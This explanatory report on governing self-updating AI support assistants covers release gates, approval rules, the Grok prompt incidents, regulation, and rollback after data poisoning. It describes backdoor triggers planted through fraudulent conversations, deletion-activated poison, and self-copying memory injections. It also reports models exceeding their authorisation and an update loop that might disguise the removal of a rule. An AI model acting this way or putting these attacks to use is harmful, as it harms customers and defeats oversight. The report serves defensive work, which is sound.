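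The Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "model laziness" but fell short on staying within its authorisation. Both results may have had the same cause, since a model that stops less often to ask for permission will finish more tasks and also exceed its authority more often. An average score could have risen because of the improvement and hidden the shortfall. OpenAI's tests measured honesty and staying within scope separately, whereas its release process in April 2025 had no test for sycophancy.

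Jain compared the model with its predecessor, but also described a high standard that every model must meet before release. Only a fixed standard would stop small safety losses from adding up across versions.

### Releasing to a few users first

Written tests can't cover everything customers do, so an operator can start with a canary release, which gives a candidate that has passed the gate to a small share of users before everyone else. Lonkar advises limiting the candidate's tools, permissions and spending as well as its share of traffic. The operator should decide in advance what would stop the trial and who has the authority to stop it. The update loop must not change the candidate during the trial, or customers will be using a version that never passed the gate.

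If an agent can change records, Lonkar suggests either running it in shadow mode, where it works on real requests but its actions don't take effect, or requiring approval for each action. The shop could let the candidate draft replies and refund decisions for a week while the old version serves customers. Shadow mode can't show how customers would have responded to the new replies, so a limited live trial is still useful afterwards.

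In the live trial, staff should compare the candidate with the old version over the same days. They should track large refunds, payment requests that the payment service blocked, tool errors, refusals, and conversations passed to staff. A sudden fall in the number passed to staff deserves as much attention as a rise, because it may mean the assistant has stopped following the rule about distressed customers. Ratings are weaker evidence if the loop trained the candidate to raise them.

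Checking the numbers repeatedly also makes false alarms more likely. If staff run a separate test at the 5% significance level on each day's data for two weeks, they have about a 51% chance of at least one false alarm. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* recommends a confidence sequence, a range that remains valid however often someone checks it, though it is wider than an ordinary confidence interval. For serious violations, the shop can instead stop the trial at the first large refund paid without approval.

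A small trial can miss rare behaviour. If 5% of the shop's 20,000 rated monthly conversations go to the candidate, it handles 1,000 in a month, and only about 20 of them involve a refund above $100. Even if none of those goes wrong, the candidate could be breaking the rule 14% of the time. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing. A longer trial would help with such faults, but it may not reveal a backdoor, which appears only when someone sends the trigger. An attacker can wait to do that until every customer has the new version. The payment service must therefore keep enforcing its limit after a successful trial.

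### When the supplier changes the model

An operator that rents its model can lose a restriction when the supplier updates the model. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* found that newer GPT and Claude models gave far fewer default refusals than the earlier versions it tested, while a newer Qwen model gave more. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found more stability within model families. From Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B, for example, needless refusals rose only from 6.6% to 8.6%, and harmful answers stayed below 0.12%. Upgrading within a family may therefore be less risky than changing suppliers, but the operator still has to test the new version.

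The operator's own prompt can also affect a new model differently. Khan and colleagues let their first wrapper evolve on Claude Haiku 4.5, where it raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0.0% to 2.7%. On GPT-5.3-Codex, the same wrapper raised the rate from 1.3% to 10.7%. Its new instructions were meant to reduce needless refusals, but GPT-5.3-Codex had made none in those tests. The samples were small and neither increase is certain, but an operator could not have predicted either one from a supplier's safety scores for the bare model.

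The shop should therefore run its full test set on the new model with its own prompt, memory and tools before switching. If the supplier offers dated versions, the shop can stay on one until it finishes the tests. If the supplier may change the model without notice, a small set of daily tests can give early warning, but only of large changes.

When the supplier retires the old model, the shop can no longer run its baseline on new tests. It should save the baseline's answers and run the bridge test while both models are still available. If it waits, it can compare the new model only with saved answers to old tests, and the optimiser may already have studied some of those tests.

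## Deciding who approves a change and which changes need no approval

An approval gate protects customers only from changes that pass through it. In 2025, three changes to Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, gave the public chatbot bad instructions. People made those changes, but prompts rewritten by an update loop reach customers by a similar route.

### Three changes to Grok

In February, an xAI employee added a line to Grok's system prompt telling it to ignore sources that mention Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said the employee thought the edit would help and made it without asking anyone (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Users of X found the line because they could read Grok's prompt, and xAI removed it. Babuschkin concluded that "the system is working as it should".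 The public prompt did help people catch the edit, but only after one employee had changed Grok's answers for everyone.

On 14 May, Grok started bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about a baseball player's salary or the renaming of HBO's streaming service. xAI blamed an unauthorised prompt edit made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The company already had a review process for prompt edits, but Neowin (2025) reports that whoever made this one bypassed it. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to add checks to stop employees editing the prompt without review. It also promised a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

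The third incident began on 7 July, when xAI updated code upstream of the Grok bot. The update reactivated old instructions, and Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the lines that xAI blamed after experimenting with the instructions. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and others told it to keep its reply engaging and reflect the tone of a post, which it did even in threads full of hate speech. None of the lines was an instruction to produce hate speech, so a reviewer could easily have approved them. xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

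Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had also changed the public prompt over the 4 July weekend, telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". This complicates xAI's account, because outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed.

The published prompts didn't fully match the instructions in use. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison found that the line about offending people never appeared in the published history. The omission is understandable if the line came from old code, but anyone who checked only the public file would have missed it. xAI was updating that file by hand, and Willison recommended updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. xAI was still more open than some competitors. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025)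 found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed no system prompts for their leading systems.

### Making review the only route

In February, nothing forced the employee to get approval. In May, there was a way around the review. In July, the bad text came from code that feeds the prompt, so reading the prompt file would not have revealed it. Review protects customers only if no change can reach production without it, it covers everything that reaches the prompt, and it doesn't depend on employees remembering to ask for it.

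The shop can enforce this in its deployment system with a hash, a short string of characters that software calculates from a text and that changes if any character in the text changes.

1. Software assembles the complete prompt, including the locked rules, the general instructions and the tool descriptions.
2. Reviewers read the assembled text, with every difference from the last approved version marked.
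3. When they approve it, the deployment system stores its hash with their names.
4. Before each conversation, the service calculates the hash of the text it is about to send to the model. If the hash has no matching approval, the service uses the last approved prompt and alerts staff.

This check would have blocked the February and May edits. It would also have caught the July instructions if it ran after the upstream code added them, so it has to be the last step before the model. The shop can check the files of a classifier or a model it runs itself in the same way.

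A hash can't cover customers' messages, order details or retrieved notes, because they differ in every conversation. The software should accept these only from a fixed list of sources and keep them in marked places in the prompt. Adding a source to the list needs approval, like any other change.

Someone with administrator rights could still switch the check off. Neither the loop's account nor the people who develop the loop should have those rights, and the system should copy its logs to a place where administrators can't edit them. Separating these rights is difficult in a company with two engineers. Code-hosting services can require a second person's approval, but administrators can often bypass that requirement unless the company removes their exemption.

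An emergency may also require a change when a second reviewer is asleep. OpenAI, for example, changed GPT-4o's system prompt late on a Sunday night. The shop can let one person on duty take a few actions that it has approved in advance, such as switching off refunds, sending every conversation to staff or restoring an approved version. New wording should still wait for a second person, since even a line written to tighten a rule can have unintended effects.

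### Three levels of approval

The shop can decide in advance how much approval each kind of change needs. If every change needed two people's approval, the shop would probably stop updating its assistant or stop reading the changes.

| Change to the support assistant | Approval | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Opening hours, delivery times, help-page links, notes about a single order | None | The change affects only listed fields, agrees with the shop's own records and passes every test |
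| General instructions, saved rules, tools that can't spend money, routine retraining | One reviewer | The data sources, graders and tests are the same as before |
| Restrictions, permissions, graders, tests, the gate, the fixed baseline, this table | Two people | The loop has no permission to write to any of these |

Graders need as much protection as the refund limit because a change to a grader affects every later update. Under this scheme, the thumbs-up reward that OpenAI added before the GPT-4o update would have needed two approvals. Two people might still have approved it because the early results looked good, but they would have had a reason to ask what behaviour the new reward could encourage and whether any test measured it.

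Ordinary code should assign each change's approval level by checking which files and fields it touches. If the loop assigned the level, a prompt optimiser could describe the removal of a refund rule as a wording improvement. Any change the code doesn't recognise should go to two people. A reviewer may move a change up a level, but not down. For example, the earlier edit about settling refunds "within the conversation" changed only a general instruction, so it would go to one reviewer, who could reject it or ask for a second reviewer.

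The loop can still provide evidence for changing a restriction. For example, it might report that 60 customers a week wait more than a day for a refund between $100 and $120. A person then decides whether to propose a higher limit, and a second person has to approve it. This is separation of duties, the principle that nobody should be able to both make and approve a sensitive change. A second language model can't replace the second person, because the same misleading text could fool both models. It also helps if one of the two people is responsible for losses from refunds, because a manager whose target is to pass fewer conversations to staff has a reason to loosen the rule.

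Suppose the loop proposes 38 changes in a week and staff propose two more, both to restrictions. Thirty of the loop's changes need no approval. One reviewer spends ten minutes on each of the other eight, and two people each spend half an hour on each restriction change. This takes 3 hours and 20 minutes of staff time in total. Having two people read all 40 would take more than 13 hours, even at ten minutes per change.

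Small changes can add up, so after every 20 automatic changes, a person should read the combined difference between the current version and the last reviewed one. The loop shouldn't be able to make another change until that review is done.

Retraining fits this scheme less well, because nobody can read a change to a model's weights. The reviewer can only examine the new data, the test results and a sample of answers. That is manageable once a month, but Cursor can release a new version every five hours, which would mean about 34 reviews a week. An operator who wants that pace has to approve a plan for retraining instead of each version. The plan would fix the data sources, the reward, the tests and the largest loss the gate may accept, and two people would have to approve any change to it.

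### What the FDA approves in advance

Medical device makers in the United States can already get approval for a plan of this kind from the FDA, which regulates medicines and medical devices. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how the maker of a device that uses AI can describe future changes when it applies to sell the device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application for each one. National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) dates the first version of the guidance to 4 December 2024 and the final one to 18 August 2025.

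The plan has three parts: a description of the planned changes, the maker's method for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Under the 2024 text, which Innolitics reproduces, the testing method should keep the device safe and effective "across the intended use populations". A retrained device that improves on average but gets worse for one group of patients shouldn't pass.

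Plans also have to be narrow. The law firm King & Spalding quotes a related 2024 FDA draft on medical devices in general, which calls for "only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated". The shop could write an acceptable plan for updating delivery times from the courier's records. A plan to improve how the assistant handles refunds would be too broad, because no test could cover every change it might allow.

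The guidance makes nonbinding recommendations for AI-enabled devices that go through the FDA's main application routes, so it does not apply to a shop's AI assistant. Its most useful lesson for other operators is that someone outside the development team should approve the limits before the loop produces a candidate, so that the limits are not chosen to justify it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

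The EU's AI Act uses a similar idea for high-risk AI systems. Before these systems go on sale or into use, they must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, but a system that continues to learn can change without one if the provider specified the changes in the first assessment and in its technical documentation.

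The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) is a think tank's analysis that had support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft. It suggests that the Commission's guidance should include reconfigured filters, replaced guardrails, new safety thresholds and revised system prompts that unlock new abilities among the changes that may affect compliance. An update that deleted a restriction could therefore require a new assessment even if the model's weights stayed the same. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines, so it was unclear when routine retraining would count as a substantial modification.

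One of CERRE's examples resembles the July failure at xAI. A hospital uses one AI system to estimate each patient's risk before surgery and another to raise an alarm if a patient gets worse afterwards. The alarm system sets its threshold using the first system's risk score. The maker of the first system then updates it under an approved plan. The update improves accuracy for elderly patients but changes what the scores mean. The alarms may become less reliable as a result, although nobody has changed the alarm system and no single change was substantial. An approval scheme should therefore list, for each part, the other parts that use its output, and staff should test those too when it changes.

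One weakness of the EU approach, which the FDA's doesn't share, is that the company that benefits from a broad plan can often approve it. For most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, the provider carries out the conformity assessment without an outside body, although authorities can investigate later. CERRE notes that the scope of the first assessment determines how much a provider has to reassess afterwards, which gives the provider a reason to make its plan broad.

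CERRE also cites EU product guidance under which a maker needn't repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. This makes sense for a machine with a new motor but is risky for a retrained language model, because training on an unrelated task can weaken its refusals.

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the Act also requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that a model's outputs can change the data it later receives, so its training data no longer represents its inputs. Article 15 also calls for measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. The poisoning rule clearly covers fraudsters who plant conversations. The rule on biased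 outputs fits a lost refund limit less well, since the limit can disappear without anything most people would call bias. Article 15's general requirement that a system perform consistently throughout its life probably covers that case better.

None of these high-risk requirements applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them.

| High-risk systems | Requirements apply from |
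|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| Products, or their safety components, under the EU safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market before these dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An old system that keeps updating itself could therefore become subject to the Act. Under the same regulation, some systems that meet the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, can count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

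The shop's assistant is almost certainly not high-risk, because answering questions about orders and paying refunds are not listed uses. That would change if the company used it to rank job applicants. A company can also take on a provider's duties by substantially modifying a high-risk system it bought, so it should get legal advice before letting a loop rewrite a purchased recruitment tool. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines also cover linked AI agents whose combined actions serve a high-risk purpose.

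### Security guidance from OWASP and NIST

Operators outside these laws can use voluntary guidance. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that advises on software security, includes data and model poisoning in its *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025*. It recommends recording where data came from and how it changed, keeping versions of datasets, restricting the model's exposure to unverified sources and testing with simulated attacks. It also suggests keeping user-supplied information in a separate database, so that an operator can correct it without retraining the model. Until someone corrects bad information in that database, an agent can still retrieve it and act on it.

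The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers poisoning and update control in separate publications. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) describes defences such as cleaning the training data and using training methods that limit the influence of bad examples, and warns that existing defences have limitations. NIST's catalogue of security controls, *SP 800-53*, is more useful on approvals. It includes separation of duties, testing changes before use, and an optional control requiring two qualified people to authorise changes to selected parts of a system. NIST wrote the catalogue for information systems in general, so an operator has to decide which parts to select. For an update loop, those parts should include the graders, restriction tests and locked rules.

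Neither organisation says how many poisoned examples are safe to accept or which prompt edits can skip review, so an operator has to set those limits from its own tests.

### When approval becomes a formality

The main objection to human approval is that it slows updates down and soon stops working. A reviewer who has approved 200 good edits expects the next one to be good. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found a similar effect in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), where volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Searching an image is different from reading a prompt, so these percentages may not carry over. But a prompt reviewer is also looking for something rare, and doesn't know what form it will take.

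Reviewers can also trust a machine's recommendation too much. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read breast scans, each shown with a category that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80% of scans when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced dropped from 82% to 46%. A reviewer who sees "passed all 400 tests" above a prompt edit is in a similar position.

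These findings are a good reason not to send every change to a person, but a weaker reason not to send a few. If ordinary code handles the changes to opening hours, more of the changes that reach the reviewer, as a share of the total, will be ones that should be rejected. Keeping edits short also helps. SmartBear, which sells code-review software, studied 2,500 reviews at Cisco and found that reviewers caught fewer defects per line in larger changes. It advises reviewing no more than 400 lines of code at once. Part of the reason may be that large changes contain more routine code, but few people would read a completely rewritten prompt as carefully as three changed lines.

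The order in which the reviewer sees information probably matters too. The shop can show the old and new wording first, ask the reviewer to record a decision, and only then reveal the test results and the optimiser's reasons. When a change needs two people, neither should see the other's decision until both have recorded one, because a second reviewer, like a second model judge, adds no protection by repeating the first one's mistakes.

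The shop can also test whether its reviewers are paying attention. Each month, staff could add four bad edits to the 35 or so single-reviewer edits, preferably using candidates the shop has already rejected. The deployment system would block these four even if a reviewer approved them. The planted edits would add about 11% to the reading time, but they might also make reviewers more alert. In the image experiment, volunteers missed 30% of the tools when one image in a hundred contained one, and 16% when one in ten did. If reviewers approve two of the four planted edits, the shop should make its real edits smaller or send fewer for review before relying on the reviewers' approval again.

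## Rolling back an update and removing the bad data

Even attentive reviewers will miss some bad updates, so the shop needs a plan for undoing them. Restoring an old version is quick, but the data that caused the fault stays stored unless someone removes it.

### Why restoring the old version isn't enough

Suppose the shop retrains on the first of each month, using the best-rated conversations from the previous three months. In February, fraudsters plant 200 conversations that share an odd phrase. The version released on 1 March pays any refund up to $100 when a customer uses that phrase. Staff notice on 10 March and restore the February version, which stops the strange refunds. But nobody removes the 200 conversations, so the scheduled retraining on 1 April includes them again and the backdoor comes back. By then the stored conversations also include new bad examples, because the fraudsters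 gave five-star ratings to the conversations in which the March version paid them.

A harmless habit returned to OpenAI's models in much the same way. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT also favoured metaphors about goblins and other creatures. In March 2026 OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and employees who tested it noticed the goblins immediately. The case shows that a fix to the live product can come too late for a model already in training, although there was no attacker and OpenAI didn't restore old weights.

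### The recovery steps

1. Stop the loop, including scheduled retraining, prompt edits and memory writes. Otherwise it may replace the restored version or overwrite evidence. If customers are losing money, switch off the affected tool at the same moment.
2. Return to an approved version. This comes before the investigation because finding the cause can take days (restoring GPT-4o alone took OpenAI about 24 hours).
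3. Find what the bad data touched. Staff should do this before deleting anything, because a deleted record can no longer lead them to its copies.
4. Remove the bad data and everything derived from it. Keep a sealed copy for investigators where no training job can read it.
5. Rebuild from a trusted snapshot, meaning one saved before the first bad record arrived. The version restored in step 2 may be too recent, since staff chose it before they knew when the attack began.
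6. Retest the rebuilt version on every restriction, and on the newly discovered trigger.
7. Restart the loop, with a person reviewing its first few updates.

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre gives a similar order for AI incidents in general and advises that containment be reversible and stop ongoing harm first. CoSAI's *Defending AI Systems* describes an industry coalition's ready-made playbooks, including ones for poisoned training data and planted memories.

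How far back step 5 has to go depends on how the loop trains. If each month's model starts from the previous month's weights, every version after the first poisoned one is suspect. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a chapter of a course on secure AI, notes that many organisations alternate small updates with a periodic full retraining, which can remove biases that have built up over the small updates. Periodic full retraining would also give the shop cleaner versions to roll back to.

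### What to restore together

A release should have one version number that covers all its parts, and a hash for each part. If staff restore only some of the parts, customers get a combination that nobody has tested.

| Part left out of the rollback | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Model weights | The old prompt lacks instructions that the newer model needs |
| System prompt | Instructions written for the newer model mislead the old one |
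| Memory | Notes saved by the bad version steer the restored one |
| Safety classifier | Its threshold suits a different model's answers |
| Tools and permissions | The old prompt relies on a check that a tool no longer makes |
| Data snapshot | The next retraining learns the bad examples again |
| Graders and tests | New scores aren't comparable with the ones that justified approval |

Restoring an old prompt while keeping a newer model can create a mismatch that is easy to overlook. Suppose the February model follows the sentence "Never issue a refund above $100 without a staff member's approval." The April model, after more training on pleased customers, follows it only when the prompt also includes a worked example, which staff added in April. If staff later restore the February prompt but keep the April model, the assistant issues a $140 refund without approval. Comparing the restored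 prompt with the approved text would not reveal the problem.

GPT-5.5, for example, needed a matching prompt. OpenAI had added an instruction against mentioning goblins to Codex, so restoring the earlier Codex prompt would have let the model mention them again. A prompt change made for a new model can also affect an older one. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a length limit added to the coding tool's prompt in preparation for Claude Opus 4.7. The limit also applied to the older Opus 4.6, and scores on one evaluation fell by 3% for both models. Anthropic now restricts model-specific instructions to the model they target.

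Restoring an old memory snapshot can bring back notes that customers have since asked the shop to delete. The shop therefore needs to keep a separate list of deletions and reapply them after every restore.

### Tracing a behaviour to its source

If the operator kept records, searching them takes the fewest resources of any method. OpenAI began with live traffic and found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. It then compared answers to the same training tasks that did and didn't mention such creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the Nerdy reward scored the answers with creatures higher. Finally, it searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing the creature words. Answers from earlier models had probably carried the habit into that data. Such a search takes hours or days of staff time but finds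 only patterns that someone thinks to look for.

Comparing versions is slower when several changes overlap. Users complained in March and April 2026 that Claude Code had got worse, and Anthropic traced this to three changes released on 4 March, 26 March and 16 April. Each affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Two unrelated experiments also hid one of the faults from Anthropic's staff, who needed more than a week to confirm its cause. Staff found the harmful length limit by removing lines from the prompt and running a broader set of tests. Removing each line of a 30-line prompt in turn and running 600 tests each time takes 18,000 test conversations.

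Retraining without a suspect batch gives the strongest evidence, but each attempt requires a full training run plus its tests. If one of twelve weekly batches is bad, the same halving search that works for saved notes finds it in about four runs. The search fails when the poison is spread across batches. If 200 poisoned conversations are split evenly between two batches, removing either one leaves 100, which may be enough to preserve the backdoor, and staff would wrongly clear both. Adding one suspect batch at a time to older, trusted data avoids this mistake. It won't help against an attacker who planted 17 conversations a week for twelve weeks, and staff then have to go back to searching for shared phrases and accounts.

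Researchers have also tried to estimate each example's influence without retraining. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses such estimates to find poisoned examples and remove their effects. Staff can use the estimates to decide which conversations to read first, though a retraining run is still the better test of whether those conversations caused the behaviour.

### Removing poison without retraining

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen examples had never been in its training set. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods on a small image classifier and on GPT-2, an early language model. They gave each method every poisoned example and up to 10% of the original training compute. No method consistently matched a model retrained without the poisoned examples.

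Results depended heavily on the attack. Further training on clean data raised one image classifier's accuracy from 81.7% to 87.7% after poisoning had lowered it across all inputs. The same method usually failed against attacks on specific inputs. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to get the poisoned examples wrong, reduced the same classifier to random guessing. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poison moves the weights further than ordinary examples do, and in a direction that clean examples don't correct.

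Newer results are mixed. *DUP* (2025) first detects poisoned examples from a language model's internal activity, then trains a small add-on to remove what the model learned from them. It reports consistent success across several attacks and models. *MUBox* (2025) found that how well unlearning worked on image models varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack.

Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, explain how gradient ascent can appear to work when it hasn't. Suppose a poisoned text classifier gives the attacker's label *y*\* a probability p(y\*) when a trigger is present. The training loss is −log p(y\*), and its slope with respect to each label's raw score *z* is

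∂L/∂z(y\*) = p(y\*) − 1, and ∂L/∂z(k) = p(k) for every other label *k*

Gradient ascent moves the scores in the direction of these slopes, so it lowers the score for the attacker's label and raises the scores for all the others. The trigger may then push messages towards a different wrong label. If the shop's safety classifier has only the labels "allow" and "block", a phrase that used to get attacks allowed could start getting harmless messages blocked, and the classifier would still pass a test for the original backdoor alone.

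Chapagain and colleagues' own method trains on pairs of messages that are identical except for the trigger, and penalises any difference between the two outputs. It reduced this shifting in tests on classifiers, some of them built on 7-billion-parameter language models. But the operator has to know the trigger or reconstruct it, and the researchers say the method offers no formal guarantee of removal. They also didn't test it on an agent that writes replies and calls tools.

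Retraining removes only the poison that staff have found. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, researchers manipulated 1% of a training set, and retraining without 80% of the manipulated examples still didn't remove the harm. An unlearning method called SSD, which weakens the weights most closely tied to known bad examples, removed one simple backdoor when the researchers had identified only 10% of the poison. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) improved on SSD and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. But an operator can't count on SSD, because it was among the eight methods that failed to match retraining in the tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues.

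Removing data can activate an attack. In *Hidden Poison*, Di, Douglas and colleagues describe an attacker who plants poisoned examples along with others that mask their effect, then asks the operator to delete the masking examples. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) reports a related attack in which unlearning clean data strengthens a hidden backdoor. A shop that honours customers' deletion requests should therefore rerun its tests after the next retraining, even if the deleted conversations looked harmless.

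Fine-tuning again on a few thousand conversations takes little compute, so unlearning has little to offer the shop. A company whose training run lasts weeks has more reason to use it, but the evidence supports it only as a temporary measure until a clean model is ready. If staff suspect they may have missed some of the poisoned data, they should drop everything from the suspect accounts and dates, even though this will remove some good examples.

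### Planted memories and their copies

A planted note is easier to remove than a trained behaviour. When *MemPoison* (2026) deleted the identified note from an agent's memory and ran the request again, over 90% of the corrupted answers returned to normal at each of three difficulty levels. Removal is harder if the agent copied the note before anyone found it.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory systems by planting one instruction in a tool's output and then letting agents carry on with ordinary tasks. An agent that retrieves the instruction and acts on it saves a record of what it did, and that record can contain the instruction again. Of the later sessions in which GPT-5.6 Luna retrieved planted content, 18–40% included such a copy, depending on the memory system. The range rose to 37–63% when the researchers tuned the instruction to each system. In those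 sessions, deleting only the original would have left a working copy behind.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that a rollback should cover everything investigators can find that descends from the planted note, including summaries, skills and trained checkpoints. To make these descendants traceable, the software can store with each new note the identifiers of the notes that were in the agent's context when it wrote it. Staff can then start at the planted note and follow the links forward. But if every note lists five parents, most of the memory may soon count as a descendant. It's then simpler to restore a snapshot from before the attack and add back the notes that staff have checked.

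Asking the agent to clean up its own memory is unreliable. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MemSecBench*, tested this with 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. On average, the agents removed the planted content in 86.3% of cases, but in only 56.1% did they also keep all the harmless memory they needed. With one memory system, A-MEM, that second figure ranged from 21% to 93% depending on the agent software and model. Losing harmless memories can make an agent less accurate. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) tested a repair method that weakens suspicious memories and then restores the harmless ones. Without the restoring step, one agent's accuracy was 67%, compared with 85% at best.

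Records of where an agent's notes came from help more than scanning their text. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed standard format for agent memory, compared seven recovery procedures on 30 planted entries. Scores ran from 0 to 1 and combined how well each procedure removed the poison, kept useful notes and prevented the poison's return. Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored best, at 0.64, while a scanner for suspicious content scored 0.036, because plausible false statements don't look like attacks. The developers also built the benchmark, so the exact scores deserve some caution. Apart from wiping the memory, no automatic procedure could remove an instruction embedded in an otherwise genuine note, so a person has to rewrite those notes.

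### What an audit record must hold

An outside investigator should be able to work out what changed, why it changed and whom it affected without relying on the staff's memories. For each update, the shop should keep:

- the release number and the hash of every part, before and after
- the identifier, source, date and score of each training example, including examples the filters rejected
- the training settings, or the feedback and instructions that the prompt optimiser received
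- every test result, including failures, with the versions of the tests and graders
- who approved the change, when, and what they had in front of them
- when the version went live, what share of customers used it, and when it was withdrawn
- every later deletion, restoration and manual edit

An agent's memory needs its own records. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) stores, with each note, which agent wrote it, how it arrived, how much the system trusted that agent at the time, and a dated list of changes. If the agent can act, investigators also need its tool calls and their results. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre also lists whether any data left the organisation and whether anyone broadened the agent's permissions.

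The record is useful only if nobody can alter it without being noticed. The software behind *memorywire* only adds entries to its log, but anyone with write access to the file can still delete them. Its developers plan to include in each entry a hash of the previous one, so that a changed or missing entry breaks the chain. Someone who controls the whole file could rebuild the chain, so the developers also propose regularly copying the log to storage that doesn't allow changes.

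Keeping all this text conflicts with customers' right to have their data deleted. The shop can delete a conversation and keep its identifier, date and hash. An investigator can then confirm that the conversation was in the training set but can't read it, so some attacks will be impossible to reconstruct fully.

### When the loop should stop itself

Ordinary code outside the loop should check for signs of trouble and pause all updates when it finds one. A false alarm only briefly delays the shop's improvements, so the check can be fairly sensitive.

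| Signal | Automatic response |
|---|---|
| The live version fails a restriction test twice in a row | Pause the loop and restore the approved version |
| The payment service blocks three unapproved large refunds in one day | Pause the loop and restore the approved version |
| A running part doesn't match its approved hash | Pause the loop and restore that release |
| The audit log has a gap or a broken chain | Pause the loop |
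| One source or recurring phrase exceeds its limit in the training data | Pause retraining and hold the batch |
| Refusals, handovers to staff or the use of a particular phrase change sharply | Alert a person |

The refund threshold is based on the shop's own numbers. The shop handles about 400 large refund requests a month, and its approved version wrongly tries to pay 2% of them, so about eight payments are blocked each month. By chance, three would fall on the same day roughly once a year. A version that had lost the limit would attempt about 13 a day and reach the threshold within hours. Pausing at the first blocked payment would stop the loop about twice a week, and staff would soon start ignoring the pauses.

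A change in wording should trigger an alert rather than stop the update, because most such changes are harmless. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175%, which OpenAI didn't consider especially alarming at the time. An alert then might have led someone to find the faulty reward months earlier.

Only a person should be able to restart the loop, after checking that the cause is gone. Staff who deal with customers should also be able to pause it. Users were already complaining when neither Anthropic's tests nor its employees' own use of Claude Code could at first reproduce the faults, so a stop that depended on test results would not have triggered.
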